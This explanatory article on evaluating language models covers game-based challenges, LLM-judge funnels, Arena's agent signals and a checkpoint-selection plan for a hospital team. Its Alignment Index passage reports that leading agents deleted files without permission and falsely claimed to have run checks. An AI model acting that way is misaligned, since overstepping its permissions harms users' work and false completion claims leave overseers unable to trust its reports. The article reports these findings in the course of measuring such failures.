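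The other entries are even weaker evidence that the training taught a general skill. All four entries based on the two-billion-parameter model gained 4 to 12 points on the new families, but all seven based on larger models lost 1 to 13 points. The smallest model's score was already near zero, so it could hardly fall. The larger models could already play some unfamiliar games and apparently became worse at them.

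Training on games barely changed the fixed-test totals. Li's model lost 0.1 points and Huq and Madhyastha's lost 1.9, which could be chance on a test of about 430 items. But Li's total combines large changes in opposite directions. BBH rose from 0 to 30, while IFEval fell from 69 to 52 and a test of emotional intelligence fell from 65 to 56. The initial BBH score of zero suggests that the scoring program couldn't read the original model's answers, so part of that gain may come from better formatting. The fall on IFEval is more worrying, because a model trained to follow the rules of games became worse at following other instructions.

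Both teams used the two scores together while they were still choosing a model. Huq and Madhyastha rejected a heavier training method that raised the clemscore from 53.3 to 54.9 but lowered the statscore from 41.6 to 38.7. Li scaled back the changes that training had made to the model's parameters:

new parameters = original parameters + *s* × (change from training).

Setting *s* = 0 gives the original model, and *s* = 1 gives the fully trained one. Li set a minimum clemscore and found that, among the values of *s* that met it, 0.85 gave the highest statscore.

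The hidden suites also guarded against overoptimistic development scores. Li's submitted model scored 36 points above the untrained model on the development games but 28 points above it on the final public suite. Huq and Madhyastha's gain fell from 44 to 36. The larger suite may have been harder to improve on, but both teams had also chosen between versions using only 67 episodes, which favours a version that scored well on them by chance.

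### A funnel from LLM judge to experts

Entrants in the Teaching Monster Challenge built systems that make teaching videos. Each system received a topic and a description of a learner, such as a seventh-grader who had never studied genetics, and had 30 minutes to produce a video without human help. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain how the organisers chose the winner in *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge*.

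An LLM judge scored 1,612 videos from 77 teams for accuracy, teaching logic, fit to the learner and presentation. In blind comparisons of the ten best systems, 59 people recruited online then made 246 choices between two videos. Experts then ranked the videos of the top three systems. They agreed with the crowd on first place but swapped second and third, which had been only three rating points apart.

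The judge and the crowd ranked the top ten systems differently. The judge's top two came eighth and tenth with the crowd, and the crowd's winner came fourth with the judge. The rank correlation was −0.17, though with ten systems the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The judge's scores barely separated the systems, with averages ranging only from 4.47 to 4.66 on a scale of 1 to 5.

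Lin and colleagues compared the judge's criteria with the reasons voters wrote down. One of the judge's criteria, whether a video did nothing but calculate, came up in 99.7% of the shortlisted systems' videos, almost always in the video's favour, so it couldn't distinguish between the systems. Voters most often mentioned the visuals, the coverage of the topic, the examples and the level of difficulty. The judge also scored most of these, but it gave the best systems nearly the same marks.

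Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge is good at removing weak entries but poor at ranking strong ones. Their baseline results cast doubt on the first claim. The organisers' three baselines were a simple pipeline of existing models, Google's NotebookLM, and a program that picked an existing video made by people. The judge gave them average scores of 4.25, 4.32 and 3.03, so none would have made the shortlist. Yet only the winner beat them among voters, who preferred them to the second-placed system in 20 of 27 comparisons and to the fifth-placed one in 22 of 27.

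Some of the 67 rejected teams had submitted off-topic or placeholder videos, and the judge was surely right to reject those. But the crowd never compared the rejected systems, so nobody knows how many good ones the judge removed. A later stage of a funnel can correct the order of the models it receives but can't bring back a model that an earlier stage rejected.

The voters may also have overlooked whether a video was adapted to the learner. In a separate study, people watched a video and guessed which of three learners it was for. They did better than chance with videos from the ten shortlisted systems, but not with videos the program had picked from its collection. Voters had therefore often preferred videos with no recognisable adaptation to the learner, although they were asked which video would help that learner more.

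### Arena's measurements of agents

Arena began to rank agents in June 2026, using what happens during a piece of work instead of votes between two answers. A user gives an agent a job, such as fixing a program or writing a report, and Arena randomly chooses the model that runs it. Arena (2026) describes five outcomes, which it calls signals:

| Signal | How Arena determines it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
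| Praise or complaint | whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Recovery from errors | how many further commands the agent needs after one fails |
| Invented tools | whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist |

For each signal, Arena estimates

effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome with a randomly chosen model.

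If users confirmed success in 70% of one model's tasks and in 62% on average across all models, that model's effect would be 8 percentage points. Some models run more sessions than others, so Arena weights the sessions to give every model an equal share of the average. The random choice of model matters because people might otherwise give their hardest jobs to the model they trusted most, which would make that model look worse.

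The first three signals depend on the user's reaction, as votes do, while the last two record what happened in the computer environment. None of them compares the finished work with a reference, so a report with a false figure counts as a success if the user approves it without noticing the error. Random assignment also can't fully correct for users who don't click. If people click "disapprove" when one model fails but leave without clicking when another does, the second model will look better than it is.

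Arena revised its definitions in November and now combines signals into several indexes. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on 22 November, 107 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first on task completion alone, and all three models were within 12 points on that measure, so most of Fable's lead must have come from other signals. The median task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet, so a buyer who mainly wanted finished tasks would have had good reason to choose Sonnet.

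People can also vote on agents' work, as in *Computer Agent Arena*, where they watched two anonymous agents operate a computer and voted for one. The 2,201 votes ranked the 12 agents very differently from fixed benchmarks. Correctness influenced the votes most, but people also favoured agents that communicated well and corrected their own mistakes, even when both agents completed about the same amount of the work.

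Arena's Alignment Index, a ranking from October, covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of completion. According to Arena (2026), the first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, but leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they hadn't made.

Users often can't see such failures, so a person or a program has to review the session record. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) reports that an update on 17 November brought broader reviews, clearer criteria for failure and "independent multi-lab judging". The judges are presumably language models from several developers, which would make sense because Arena had found in September that LLM judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. The rankings stayed largely the same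 after the update.

With 90,000 sessions, each model has about 3,300 on average. If a model fails in 1% of them, the standard error is only about 0.2 percentage points. Mistakes by the judges could matter much more. Suppose they catch every real failure but also wrongly flag 2% of the good sessions. The measured failure rate would then be about 3%, and two-thirds of the flagged sessions would actually be good. People would have to check samples of both flagged and unflagged sessions to find out how much to trust the index.

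Arena has also moved closer to fixed tests. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists two rankings introduced in July. One accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference, and the other uses models trained on past votes to predict new ones. The accuracy ranking could help with the fluent but wrong explanation of edema, if the accuracy check detects the error.

### What developers report

Developers' reports on their own models also use more than one kind of evidence. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported both the model's FrontierMath score and the test of whether it exceeds its permissions. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers software engineering, work as an agent, reasoning over long texts and knowledge work, as well as safeguards against misuse, users' wellbeing, honesty and alignment.

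Two releases can't establish what the whole industry does, but they show why a buyer has to check how the result under each heading was produced. A heading such as "honesty" names what the developer wanted to measure, but the result could come from an answer key, an LLM judge or a simulated task. The developer also chooses which tests to publish and how to run them. If a release cites an Arena rating, the buyer should check that it belongs to the version on offer, because Llama 4's rating came from a different version.

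### A sequence for a small team

Suppose that a hospital team is training a small open-weight model to explain letters to patients. It saves 20 versions during training, called checkpoints, and wants to release one. It can't afford to show all 20 to patients, so it needs a funnel:

| Stage | Models | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | every checkpoint | large losses of medical knowledge, unreadable answers | failure to find out what confuses a patient |
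| Games and simulated patients | about five candidates | frequent rule-breaking, losing track, not asking questions | wording that real patients dislike or misunderstand |
| Votes and questions to patients | two finalists and the current leaflet | an explanation that patients clearly like less than the leaflet | rare errors, or errors that patients can't notice |

The team should decide before it starts how large a loss it will accept at each stage. If one checkpoint is right and the other wrong on 10% of 300 medical items, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(0.1/300), or 1.8 percentage points, so the test can detect a fall of 5 points but not 2. The team should also include some general instructions, because Li's model got worse at those while its total score stayed the same.

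Small differences between checkpoints shouldn't decide which ones advance. If all 20 were equally good but differed from one another as in this example, the best would score about 2.4 points above their average by luck. It's better to keep every checkpoint that isn't clearly worse, then choose about five of those that differ from one another, and save some unused items for a final check.

In the second stage, the candidates play a few clembench games and talk to simulated patients who have misunderstood a letter. The team should record separately how many conversations each candidate finishes and how well it does in them. It should use new games as well as those from training, because improvement on familiar games carried over poorly in the LM Playschool Challenge.

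This stage can also put an upper limit on the likely rate of serious mistakes. If a model gives no dangerous advice in *n* independent conversations, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% for 100 conversations and 1% for 300. It applies only to patients like the simulated ones, and only if the team's check detects dangerous advice.

In the last stage, a clinician reads each explanation before a patient sees it. Patients then read two explanations without knowing where they came from and vote for one. They also say in their own words what the letter means and what they should do next. The comparison should include the hospital's current leaflet because even the best new model may be worse than what patients already have. About 100 votes per pair are enough to detect a large difference. If the vote is close, the team can choose the option that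 patients understood better or the one that costs less.

The team should also send one or two rejected checkpoints, picked at random, through the later stages. If patients like a rejected checkpoint as much as the finalists, the fixed tests are probably removing good models, as the LLM judge may have done in the Teaching Monster Challenge.

### The trouble with one average

Exams, games and votes measure partly different things, so averaging their scores gives a convenient single number but treats real differences as noise. Averaging makes sense when several tests measure the same thing. For example, the average of three equally noisy vocabulary tests with independent errors has a standard error smaller than a single test's by a factor of √3.

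Suppose that three candidates have these scores out of 100:

| Candidate | Fixed tests | Simulated patients | Votes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

The average gives no reason to prefer any of them. But the hospital shouldn't release C, because its explanations are popular even though it gets half of the medical items wrong. A has learned the vocabulary but often fails to find out what a patient has misunderstood. More training on conversations might help with that. B has no such obvious weakness, but it may not be good enough at anything.

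The average also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. If the candidates' fixed-test scores differ by 40 points and their vote shares by only 5, an equal-weighted average will mostly reflect the fixed tests. Stretching the votes to the same range would give them more influence but also magnify their random errors. With either scale, evaluators would still have to decide how many popular answers should make up for one wrong statement about a patient's medicine.

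The team can instead set a minimum for each score and choose among the candidates that meet all of them, much as Li did with the clemscore. When the scores disagree, the team should first look for answers the program misread, then repeat the close comparisons with new items or new patients. If C still wins the votes but fails the medical items, the team should read the explanations patients liked and mark the errors in them.
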